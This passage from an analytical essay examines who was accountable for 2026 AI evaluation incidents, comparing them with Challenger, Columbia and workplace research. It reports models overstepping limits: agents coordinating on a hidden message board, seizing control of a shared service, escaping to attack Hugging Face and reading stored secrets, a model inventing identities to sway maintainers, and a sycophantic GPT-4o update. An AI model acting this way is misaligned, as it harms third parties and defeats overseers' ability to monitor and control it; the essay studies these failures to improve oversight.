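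People can also blame the computer, which was usually a poor excuse in 1996, when software followed its programmers' instructions. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since it had told the models they were offline. But in September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they had been reckless in pursuing the task.

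This shifted attention towards the models, but Anthropic is still responsible because it trained them. The shift does change who inside the company has to answer. Whoever set up the tests is responsible for an operational failure, while biased reasoning is the responsibility of those who trained the model and assessed it before release. Anthropic also still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, so both groups bear some responsibility.

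The fourth barrier is what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, where companies claim the rights to software but not responsibility for the damage it does. The case provides little evidence about this barrier. Anthropic notified the organisations but didn't mention in its July report how its contract with Irregular divided liability. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded a security company, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. This is his general view of the law and may not hold in every country.

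In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the person nearest to an automated system, who can end up taking the blame when something goes wrong, with the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash. After accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, public accounts focused on the operators, even though they had limited control over how the automated systems behaved. Her evidence is a set of detailed cases, so it can show that this happens but not how often.

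Irregular was the nearest operator here, and Semafor reports that the AI companies pointed to a misconfiguration involving it. But Irregular built the environments, so it had much more control than Elish's operators did, and blaming it is at least partly fair. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", so it didn't simply blame its contractor.

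Anthropic connected this to the blameless postmortem, in which investigators look for faults in the system and don't punish individuals. Engineers use the method because people are more likely to admit mistakes if they won't lose their jobs over them. That is a good reason to leave out names, but not roles. In a blameless report, investigators can still write, for example, that Irregular's engineers were responsible for checking the network and that Anthropic had never asked for proof. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether someone failed to do their job or nobody had been given it.

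Irregular's own explanation was hardly more precise. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the company's postmortem in August. "Oversight" could mean that someone forgot something or that someone supervised badly, and the two would call for different remedies. The postmortem also gave no total number of attacks, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the Record that the postmortem was heavy on "marketing spin".

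METR may be able to settle some of this. Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, and employees can share confidential information with the investigators. Interviews could reveal what each company expected of the other, which can't be learned from transcripts of the models' behaviour.

A study of software engineers suggests that Elish's pattern can also appear on a smaller scale, before anything has gone wrong. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI tools. Some felt what the researchers call accountability anxiety, and unclear rules about using AI made the strain worse. Engineers still had to answer for code that a machine had helped to write, and such code takes a lot of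 effort to understand.

Evaluators who use a model to repair their test software are in a similar position. Anthropic's evaluators did this when they used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluations. If the repaired code misses a fault, the engineer who approved it in a hurry is the obvious person to blame. But one company's experience can't show how common this anxiety about blame is, and Alami and colleagues did not study evaluation teams.

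### A test that was online on purpose

Responsibility is easier to trace in UK AISI's July test, because the institute deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Anyone who thinks the test was too risky knows to ask the institute, which can defend its decision by explaining what it hoped to learn.

The models overstepped their limits even though responsibilities were clear. In the most serious of the 19 events, according to ComplexDiscovery, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. UK AISI said that the attempts failed, that it found no real-world harm and that no model had escaped its sandbox.

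Anthropic thought its models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. UK AISI's instructions did explain this, and models still went beyond the scope, which casts some doubt on this one of Anthropic's explanations. The comparison is loose because UK AISI's models had permission to go online and download tools. Working out how often models ignored their instructions also requires the number of runs, not just the number of events. Clear instructions may still have prevented many other events, but they are not enough to replace monitoring.

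Johnson reports that Irregular has argued that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking abilities. If that is right, evaluators will keep running some tests online, and whoever verifies the environment has to know whether a given test should be one of them. An engineer who finds an open connection will close it if she believes the test should be offline, and leave it alone if she believes a colleague wanted it. One of Anthropic's new rules requires outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation.

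### Too few people for the job

A team can also have a clear duty and too few people to carry it out. More than 120 of the studies in the review of responsible-AI practice mention that companies gave this work less priority than other AI development. Researchers repeatedly described the teams as severely understaffed. Senior staff tended to give new positions to product and model development, and companies often assigned their engineers there first.

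Product teams and model developers also tended to set the schedules and budgets for responsible-AI staff. When people argued for responsible-AI work that threatened to cost money or delay a launch, their leaders often resisted. In two studies, internal teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate models, but attempts to bring them in failed because the schedules didn't match and there wasn't enough money.

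Short staffing can make responsibilities unclear again. Practitioners described doing work well outside their formal roles to keep things going, and the review lists understaffing as a major cause of burnout. Suppose a tester also maintains the sandbox and writes the documentation because nobody else will. Her manager may start to treat all three as her job without deciding that they are. When she leaves, her replacement gets a job description that mentions only testing. Some studies found that nobody was clearly responsible for documentation, but they don't show that it happened this way.

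Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding support for this work because they were under pressure to survive. This may matter for AI evaluation, since many outside evaluators are also small organisations. However, testing is the whole purpose of an evaluation company, so it has less reason to treat testing as a distraction than a start-up that sells an AI product.

The review is good evidence of what practitioners experience, but weaker evidence of how understaffing affects their results. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who feel overworked may be more willing to talk to researchers, and their managers might describe the same decisions differently. The review covers studies up to August 2025, and most of them concern ordinary products, not tests for dangerous abilities.

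Before 2023, fairness testing often depended on one motivated employee, but later studies found more dedicated roles and regular procedures. Some companies now count good documentation of model tests towards an employee's performance targets. According to the review, this has kept people documenting their tests even though the work is laborious.

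## What happens when the person who can decide is not available?

A clear assignment doesn't help much if a manager has to make the next decision and doesn't answer. Suppose a tester notices on a Friday evening that a model is trying to reach a computer outside its test. She can't stop the run herself, so she writes to the head of testing and hears nothing.

The silence could have four causes. The post may be vacant. The manager may have 40 other messages to get through. He may have read her message and put off the decision because stopping could delay a launch. Or her message may have gone into a ticket system he never looks at, so he doesn't know there is anything to decide.

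A tester who gets no reply can't tell whether the post is empty, the manager is busy, the manager is avoiding the decision, or the message went astray, but the remedies differ. A deputy can cover an empty post and take work from a busy manager. If a manager avoids deciding, the team needs a rule for what happens when he doesn't reply, for example that the run stops after an hour. Neither a deputy nor a new manager would help if the message went astray, because they wouldn't receive it either.

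Overload is easy to underestimate because delays grow slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose a manager can settle ten questions in a working day, the questions arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. If *a* questions arrive on an average day, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from question to answer at 1 ÷ (10 − *a*) working days. That is half a day with eight questions a day, one day with nine, and two days with nine and a half. A manager who takes half a day to answer in a quiet month can therefore take two days in launch week, even though the load has risen by less than a fifth. The manager can answer urgent questions first, but only if somebody recognises that they are urgent.

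### Managers who avoid decisions

Researchers call managers passive or laissez-faire leaders when they hold a post but avoid its responsibilities. Their questionnaires typically ask employees whether a manager is absent when needed or avoids making decisions. An overloaded manager would probably score badly on both, so these studies can't distinguish managers who avoid decisions from managers who have too many to make.

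*The Destructiveness of Laissez-Faire Leadership Behavior* (Skogstad et al., 2007) reports a survey of 2,273 Norwegian employees. Those with passive managers reported more role ambiguity, more conflicting demands and more conflict with coworkers. They were also more distressed, and in a statistical model these problems, especially bullying, accounted for the distress. Buch (2015) draws on this study to argue that passive leadership is both a lack of leadership and a failure to meet employees' legitimate expectations.

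Everyone in the 2007 survey answered only once, so it can't show whether passive leadership or distress came first. Distressed employees may judge their managers more harshly. In *Is Avoidant Leadership a Root Cause of Subordinate Stress?* (2014), Skogstad and other colleagues followed employees over time and found that passive leadership predicted later role ambiguity. That is better evidence about the direction, although something else, such as a reorganisation, could still cause both. In *Betydningen av individuelle kjennetegn i møte med laissez-faire-ledelse* (2019), Evensen, Orlien and colleagues found the same link among 386 Norwegian employees who were also taking courses.

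*If Only My Leader Would Just Do Something!* (Barling and Frone, 2017) tested how passive managers affect workers, using a probability sample of 2,467 American workers. In their model, a passive manager leaves people with unclear, conflicting or excessive demands, which tire them mentally, and this fatigue harms their mental health and their attitude to work. This chain accounted for 48 per cent of the link between passive leadership and mental health, and 27 per cent of the link with work attitudes. These percentages don't measure how much of workers' poor mental health is due to passive managers.

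A passive manager can also make an existing problem worse. Ågotnes, Nielsen and colleagues surveyed 1,164 Norwegian workers three times over 12 months, which makes the order of events clearer than a single survey would. They reported in the journal *Work & Stress* that people who were unsure of their role experienced more conflicting demands and, as a result, more bullying. The connection was stronger under passive managers and weaker under inspiring, supportive ones.

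None of these studies measured missed faults or counted the warnings people kept to themselves, but it is reasonable to infer that some people stop reporting problems. A tester who has asked twice whether a strange result matters and heard nothing will probably make her own guess the third time.

Passive leadership may have only a small effect on the quality of work on average. Suppose its correlation with role ambiguity were 0.4. Tubre and Collins found a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. If the two correlations simply multiply, passive leadership would have a correlation of about −0.08 with performance through role ambiguity. But an average like this is a poor guide to a single emergency, such as an evening when a model is leaving its sandbox.

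### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI has changed the leader of its preparedness team, which tests whether models could cause catastrophic harm, several times. The company announced the team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of MIT, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, and later moved him to work on AI reasoning. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* dates his move to mid-2024.

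The next firm date is 29 December 2025, when Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) reported that OpenAI was publicly advertising the job. On 3 February 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, would take it (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot to do and "not much time to do it".

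About a year and a half passed between Madry's move and the advertisement. The Hans India describes Scandinaro as Madry's replacement but also states that OpenAI created the post in late 2025, and these claims can't both be right. Neither account shows that the post was empty in between, since someone could have led the team temporarily or under another title. The work did continue, because OpenAI tested o3 during this period and changed the list of risks its framework tracked.

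Scandinaro led OpenAI's preparedness team for about six months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in other teams took over its duties, which OpenAI described as "streamlining". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI.

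OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) points out that this is compatible with the arrangement the Financial Times described. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people spread across existing teams still count as a preparedness team. Constantin also acknowledges that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and that the company had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

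There is little evidence that these changes harmed testing. OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o in spring 2024, before Madry's reported move, so having someone in the post didn't guarantee enough time. None of the published complaints about its tests of o3 in 2025 mentions the lack of a head of preparedness. A vacancy could still have weakened the team's position in arguments over launch dates, but showing that would take internal records or testimony from people who were there.

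Frequent reorganisation does more direct harm, because people have to relearn whom to tell. Adnkronos lists three other safety units that OpenAI had dissolved over two years. According to ETV Bharat, Johannes Heidecke, who had led the company's safety systems, also left in the summer of 2026. An engineer who found a strange result that August might no longer have known whom to call.

Splitting the work by subject makes it harder to tell who should decide when a problem crosses subjects. Specialists will usually judge a biology result better than a general manager. But if models in a hacking test start cooperating in ways nobody intended, the problem could belong to the hacking lead, the researchers who study model behaviour or the company's security staff. OpenAI had faced this problem in the weeks before the reported reorganisation.

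### Six weeks of decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models had been leaving each other messages on a shared service inside the research environment, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

In August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and most of what outsiders know about the company's decisions comes from it. The table follows OpenAI's account.

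| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
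| 5–6 July | The flaw that had given the agents this control | Rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | Nothing further, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the models broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
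| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials found in both companies' investigations matched | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The May observation came 46 days before the break-in began, and the first alert came two weeks before the break-in. One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes from this that OpenAI knew, which is less accurate. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, whether its members told anyone, or whether they regarded what they saw as a fault to fix later.

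In May, OpenAI was still training the internal research model that later did most of the damage, and agents could use the message board and reach the internet during that training. A quicker response might have closed the agents' route to the internet and also kept the model from learning some of these habits.

When the on-call staff made their decision on 27 June, they probably didn't know that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service the day before. OpenAI reports that responders found this only after the outage in July. But the staff did know that agents in a hacking test were passing messages and using the service to reach other parts of the network.

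Responders at OpenAI identified the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, more senior people seem to have known less than the on-call staff had. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the importance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

To someone who didn't know about the message board and the May observation, the July failure looked like a more ordinary security problem. Agents had found a flaw and taken over a service, so the responders closed the flaw and rebuilt the service. They had it running again less than six hours after opening a security incident. Someone who knew the earlier history could have asked why the agents kept trying to get out and whether they would look for another way. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

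### Was anyone actually absent?

OpenAI's account doesn't show that any post was vacant. Scandinaro had been head of preparedness since February, although OpenAI doesn't say what part he played, if any. The reported break-up of his team came after the break-in, so it can't explain the decisions in June and early July. Heidecke might have left during that period, but the press reports don't give a date.

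Some managers may have been hard to reach. According to OpenAI's dates, the first alert came on a Saturday, and responders dealt with the July outage on the Sunday after a US public holiday. But by 19 July, at least, a weekend didn't prevent a decision. That day's alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in California, and staff began stopping the evaluation the same morning.

The people on duty may also have been overloaded. If the security tool raised dozens of alerts a day, they may have had only minutes for each one. OpenAI hasn't published the number of alerts or how many staff handled them, so outsiders can't check this.

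On 27 June the on-call staff investigated and gave an answer, so their decision doesn't look like avoidance. The answer may have been wrong, but a manager who had delegated such decisions to them might reasonably have thought the system was working. Employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring months before, according to a New York Times report relayed by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, so the executives may have been less willing to act earlier.

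The published record best fits the explanation that information wasn't passed on. One team saw the problem in May and on-call staff saw more of it in June, but the leaders of the July response apparently knew about neither observation. After 20 July, staff across the company joined the response and reported regularly to executives, so senior people were available once they knew what had happened.

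A weakness of this explanation is that it comes from the company and suits its leaders. "Not apparent" could mean that nobody told them, or that they received a report mentioning the message board but missed that line or didn't think it mattered. An overloaded manager might well miss such a line, so the two explanations can overlap. OpenAI also refers only to leaders responsible for incident detection and response, which leaves open what other executives knew.

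Outside investigators can't settle this yet, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That excludes the May observation, the June alert and most of the response to the outage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The report includes what the on-call staff advised, but not what they thought would happen if they stopped the run.

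OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves, and to clarify who may pause an activity and who must approve its return. This is indirect evidence that people had been unsure about these responsibilities. Companies sometimes write down rules that everyone already follows, but that seems less likely after this incident.

### How much does hindsight excuse?

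OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The appeal to hindsight is partly a fair defence. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had been told how a conflict ended rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Anyone who reads the alert of 27 June after learning about Hugging Face will also find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

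Alerts are also less surprising during a hacking test, because testers have asked the models to hack. Suppose the security tool raises 100 alerts a month during such tests and only one points to a real escape. A responder who dismisses them all will be right 99 times, and the one mistake will look inexcusable afterwards. The real figures would show how well this defence works, but OpenAI hasn't released them.

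The defence is weaker for the May observation. Agents were using the internet against the test's rules, so staff didn't have to predict an attack on another company to see that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the observation as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

It is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then, responders knew that agents had taken control of a service that was supposed to help contain them. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had discovered. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed after the rebuild, so the fixes seemed to work. But the agents had just shown that they could find new flaws in this service, so the responders had good reason to expect another, even if they couldn't have identified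 it in advance.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, without enough supervision. This is an allegation, and to prove it, his office would need to show what particular people knew before 7 July. The court process could reveal the emails and incident notes that OpenAI's report leaves out.

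### Should the people on duty decide?

A team could let the people watching a test stop it without a manager's approval as soon as it met a condition written down in advance. This would be faster than waiting for a manager. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a manager who answered the next morning could have been too late. On 19 July, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI's own systems less than three hours after the alert.

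The people on duty assessed the run on 27 June and advised letting it continue. OpenAI doesn't say whether they could have stopped it themselves or whether someone else acted on their advice. Either way, giving them more authority would have changed little if they still thought the run was safe.

If a written rule had required stopping the test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission or used a shared service to get into other systems, the team in May and the responders in June would both have had to stop it. They wouldn't have needed to understand the message board or guess what the agents might do with it.

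The case for a strict rule depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. If *p* is the chance that an alert points to a real escape, *L* is the cost of letting an escape continue and *C* is the cost of a pause, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a pause delays testing by one day and an escape does as much harm as a 200-day delay. Pausing then makes sense whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 in 200. In the earlier example, where one alert in 100 is real, the team should pause for every alert, even though 99 in 100 pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

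Someone on call may be reluctant to stop a run, because her colleagues will complain on Monday if she stops it for nothing, while much of the harm from letting a dangerous run continue may fall on another company, as it did on Hugging Face. A rule made in advance protects her, because she can point to it instead of defending her own judgement. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

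Strict rules have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A hundred pauses a month could make it impossible to finish a test, and people might start looking for ways around the rule. More precise alerts would help, as would pausing only the agents involved. OpenAI also argues that models can misbehave in new ways that don't fit existing categories, and nobody can write a condition for behaviour they haven't imagined. This is less of a problem for conditions about boundaries than for conditions about behaviour. An agent could leave a sandbox in a way nobody had thought of, but the condition "an agent is on the internet without permission" would still cover it if the agent got online.

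Even with full authority, an on-call engineer can't carry out a decision to stop a model if she doesn't know that it's running. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the research model and related models. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running.

The case for leaving the decision to the people on duty is much weaker for restarting a test than for stopping one. A single observation can justify a pause, but to restart safely, someone has to know what has gone wrong over several weeks, including things that other teams saw. On 7 July, that meant knowing about the internet access in May and the message board in June, as well as the flaw that the responders had just fixed.

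## Why do warnings from inside a team fail to stop a test or a launch?

OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't hear about the agents' message board until it was too late. Other warnings reach people who could act on them, but the test or launch goes ahead anyway. The most closely studied case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed it.

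### How NASA got used to a faulty joint

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a faulty joint design. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

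In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used interviews and NASA's records to work out how competent engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of these rings. The design didn't allow for any erosion, so engineers investigated. They judged the damage acceptable because they concluded that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and that a second ring would hold if the first failed.

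The next flights came back safely, which seemed to prove the engineers right. When erosion appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. By 1985 they were accepting worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a standard because none has yet caused harm.

A run of safe flights is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 12 per cent. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 70 per cent, so the good record before Challenger was likely even for a very dangerous vehicle. None of those 24 flights had launched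 in such cold weather.

Schedule pressure made the drift harder to see. NASA had promised frequent flights, and in Vaughan's account the engineers put the schedule first without being ordered to. They assumed they needed hard data to delay a launch, and a worry about a joint that had always worked didn't count.

The people involved also knew different things. *The Challenger Launch Decision* uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers keep people from learning what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes how this secrecy made the drift worse.

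On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who made the final decision did not know about the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

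### Columbia's fixed date and unanswered requests

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described a similar history. NASA's design rules didn't allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to see it as a maintenance problem.

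NASA's leaders had also set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for an important section of the International Space Station, and NASA circulated a screensaver that counted down to it. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had hit one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers decided not to class this as an anomaly that they had to resolve before flying again, and the next two flights went ahead, including Columbia's, which was the second.

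A fixed deadline helps a team plan only if somebody can drop some of the work or move the date. NASA had used up most of the slack in its schedule, so any serious investigation of the foam would have put its deadline at risk.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests, and none produced a picture. Managers wanted to know whether the pictures were mandatory, but the engineers couldn't show that they were without knowing how bad the damage was. One engineer wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible, but he never sent it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

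The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the wing. It listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes, along with years of tight resources and shifting priorities, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

### Drift or gamble?

Vaughan concluded that Challenger's managers didn't think they were taking an unusual risk. She found that they had largely followed NASA's rules, and that engineers had approved the joint for flight after flight. She had begun her research expecting to find misconduct. That would have been a simpler explanation: managers knew the launch was dangerous and risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

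The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If managers gambled, replacing them could help, but if the standard drifted, their replacements would inherit it and read the same reassuring reports. The Columbia accident supports Vaughan on this point, because it involved a different part of the shuttle and happened after NASA had reformed its safety system. Vaughan also points out that in both cases the problem built up over years, which gave people many chances to step in.

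But some people at Thiokol and NASA did recognise the danger. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew. That summer NASA made the joint problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, so the managers who signed the waivers knew about the problem. Vaughan can reply that such waivers had become routine, and that the shuttle flew five more times with Thiokol's approval after Boisjoly's memo. Her account still explains how the risk came to be accepted over the years better than it explains the evening before the launch, when the engineers saw the danger and their managers overruled them.

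OpenAI's test environments may have drifted in a similar way. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites three people who said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work and didn't always test the changes for security problems. Each small change would have seemed harmless as long as nothing went wrong. OpenAI told Reuters that it now conducts regular reviews.

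The missing reviews could also be the result of plain neglect. Normalization of deviance requires somebody to notice a departure from the standard and accept it, as the on-call staff did when they let a run continue in June 2026. Reuters' sources don't describe anyone doing that with the reviews.

### Why people keep quiet

Many warnings never reach a manager. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came across one reason while studying drug errors in eight hospital units. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that units with better leadership and teamwork had more mistakes on record, the opposite of what she expected. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then visited the units and found that nurses in some of them talked openly about mistakes while nurses in others feared punishment. The better units were probably reporting a larger share of their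 errors, though eight units are too few to be sure.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied psychological safety in 51 teams at an office furniture company. She defined it as a shared belief that team members can safely take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. Members rated seven statements about their team, including that it often holds mistakes against people. They also reported how often the team sought feedback and discussed its errors, and people outside the team rated its performance.

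In Edmondson's study, teams with more psychological safety learned more, and teams that learned more performed better. Her analysis suggested that learning explained the link between safety and performance. However, all the teams worked for one company, and success may also make people feel safer. The study didn't measure whether anyone's warning prevented an accident.

An evaluator with a vague doubt about a model has the same reasons to stay silent as someone on call does to let a run continue. Psychological safety makes it less risky to be wrong, so it should help most with early, uncertain doubts. But it can't make a manager act on them. The Challenger launch went ahead even though Thiokol's engineers had said clearly what they thought.

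### Who has to prove what?

Engineers normally have to show that a vehicle is safe before it flies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Columbia's engineers instead had to prove the situation was unsafe. Boisjoly said much the same about the meeting on the evening before Challenger's launch. This reversal matters most when the evidence is too weak to prove either.

In April 2025 OpenAI had weak evidence about an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger.

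OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

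The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and it later said the launch had been "the wrong call".

An invented example shows how informative the testers' unease might have been. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 60 faulty ones and 135 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about a 31 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 10 per cent for updates in general. A company would still launch that update if it required proof of danger to hold it back, but not if it required proof of safety to launch.

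The user trial should hardly have changed this estimate. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could do at least as well in such a trial as a good one. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial didn't have the right signals to detect the problem.

Testers spoke up before this launch, and OpenAI considered what they said. The company's review doesn't mention a deadline, but it does say that OpenAI had used its tests of deception and similar behaviour more to track progress than to block launches. The testers who raised doubts had no result that could stop a release by itself.

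OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch in future, even when its measurements look good. In the invented example, blocking every update that makes testers uneasy would stop 135 sound updates along with the 60 faulty ones. That may be acceptable for a chatbot update, which can wait a few days. A less disruptive rule would treat unease as a reason to run another test, and hold the update only until the result comes in.

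The company wrote the review itself and left out how many testers objected and how strongly. But it was admitting a mistake, which makes its account more credible on the main point.

### The employees who asked for more monitoring

The deadline played a much clearer part in another case at OpenAI. The New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, September 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

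According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move "as quickly as possible" to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The comments the Times reported didn't address what the executives had written.

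The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its report calls for some caution, but its reporters saw the messages. Better monitoring would plausibly have helped, since OpenAI's models spent days breaking into Hugging Face before the company noticed. Without the full emails, though, readers can't tell what the employees asked for or whether it would have caught this attack.

The executives' decision seems closer to a knowing trade-off than the Challenger launch was in Vaughan's account. They had read a warning about monitoring and answered it with a release date. But they may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough because earlier tests had caused no visible harm, which would be drift. Their messages to one another about the risk could settle this. If they thought a serious escape was likely and went ahead, they knowingly took the risk. If they never discussed it, they probably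 saw the emails as a complaint about an ordinary part of the job.

Warnings from outside OpenAI sometimes depended on personal contacts. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, told the Times that his group's report of a serious flaw languished in the official system in September 2026. It reached the right engineers after he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, all of whom were responsive.

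### The warnings of November 2026

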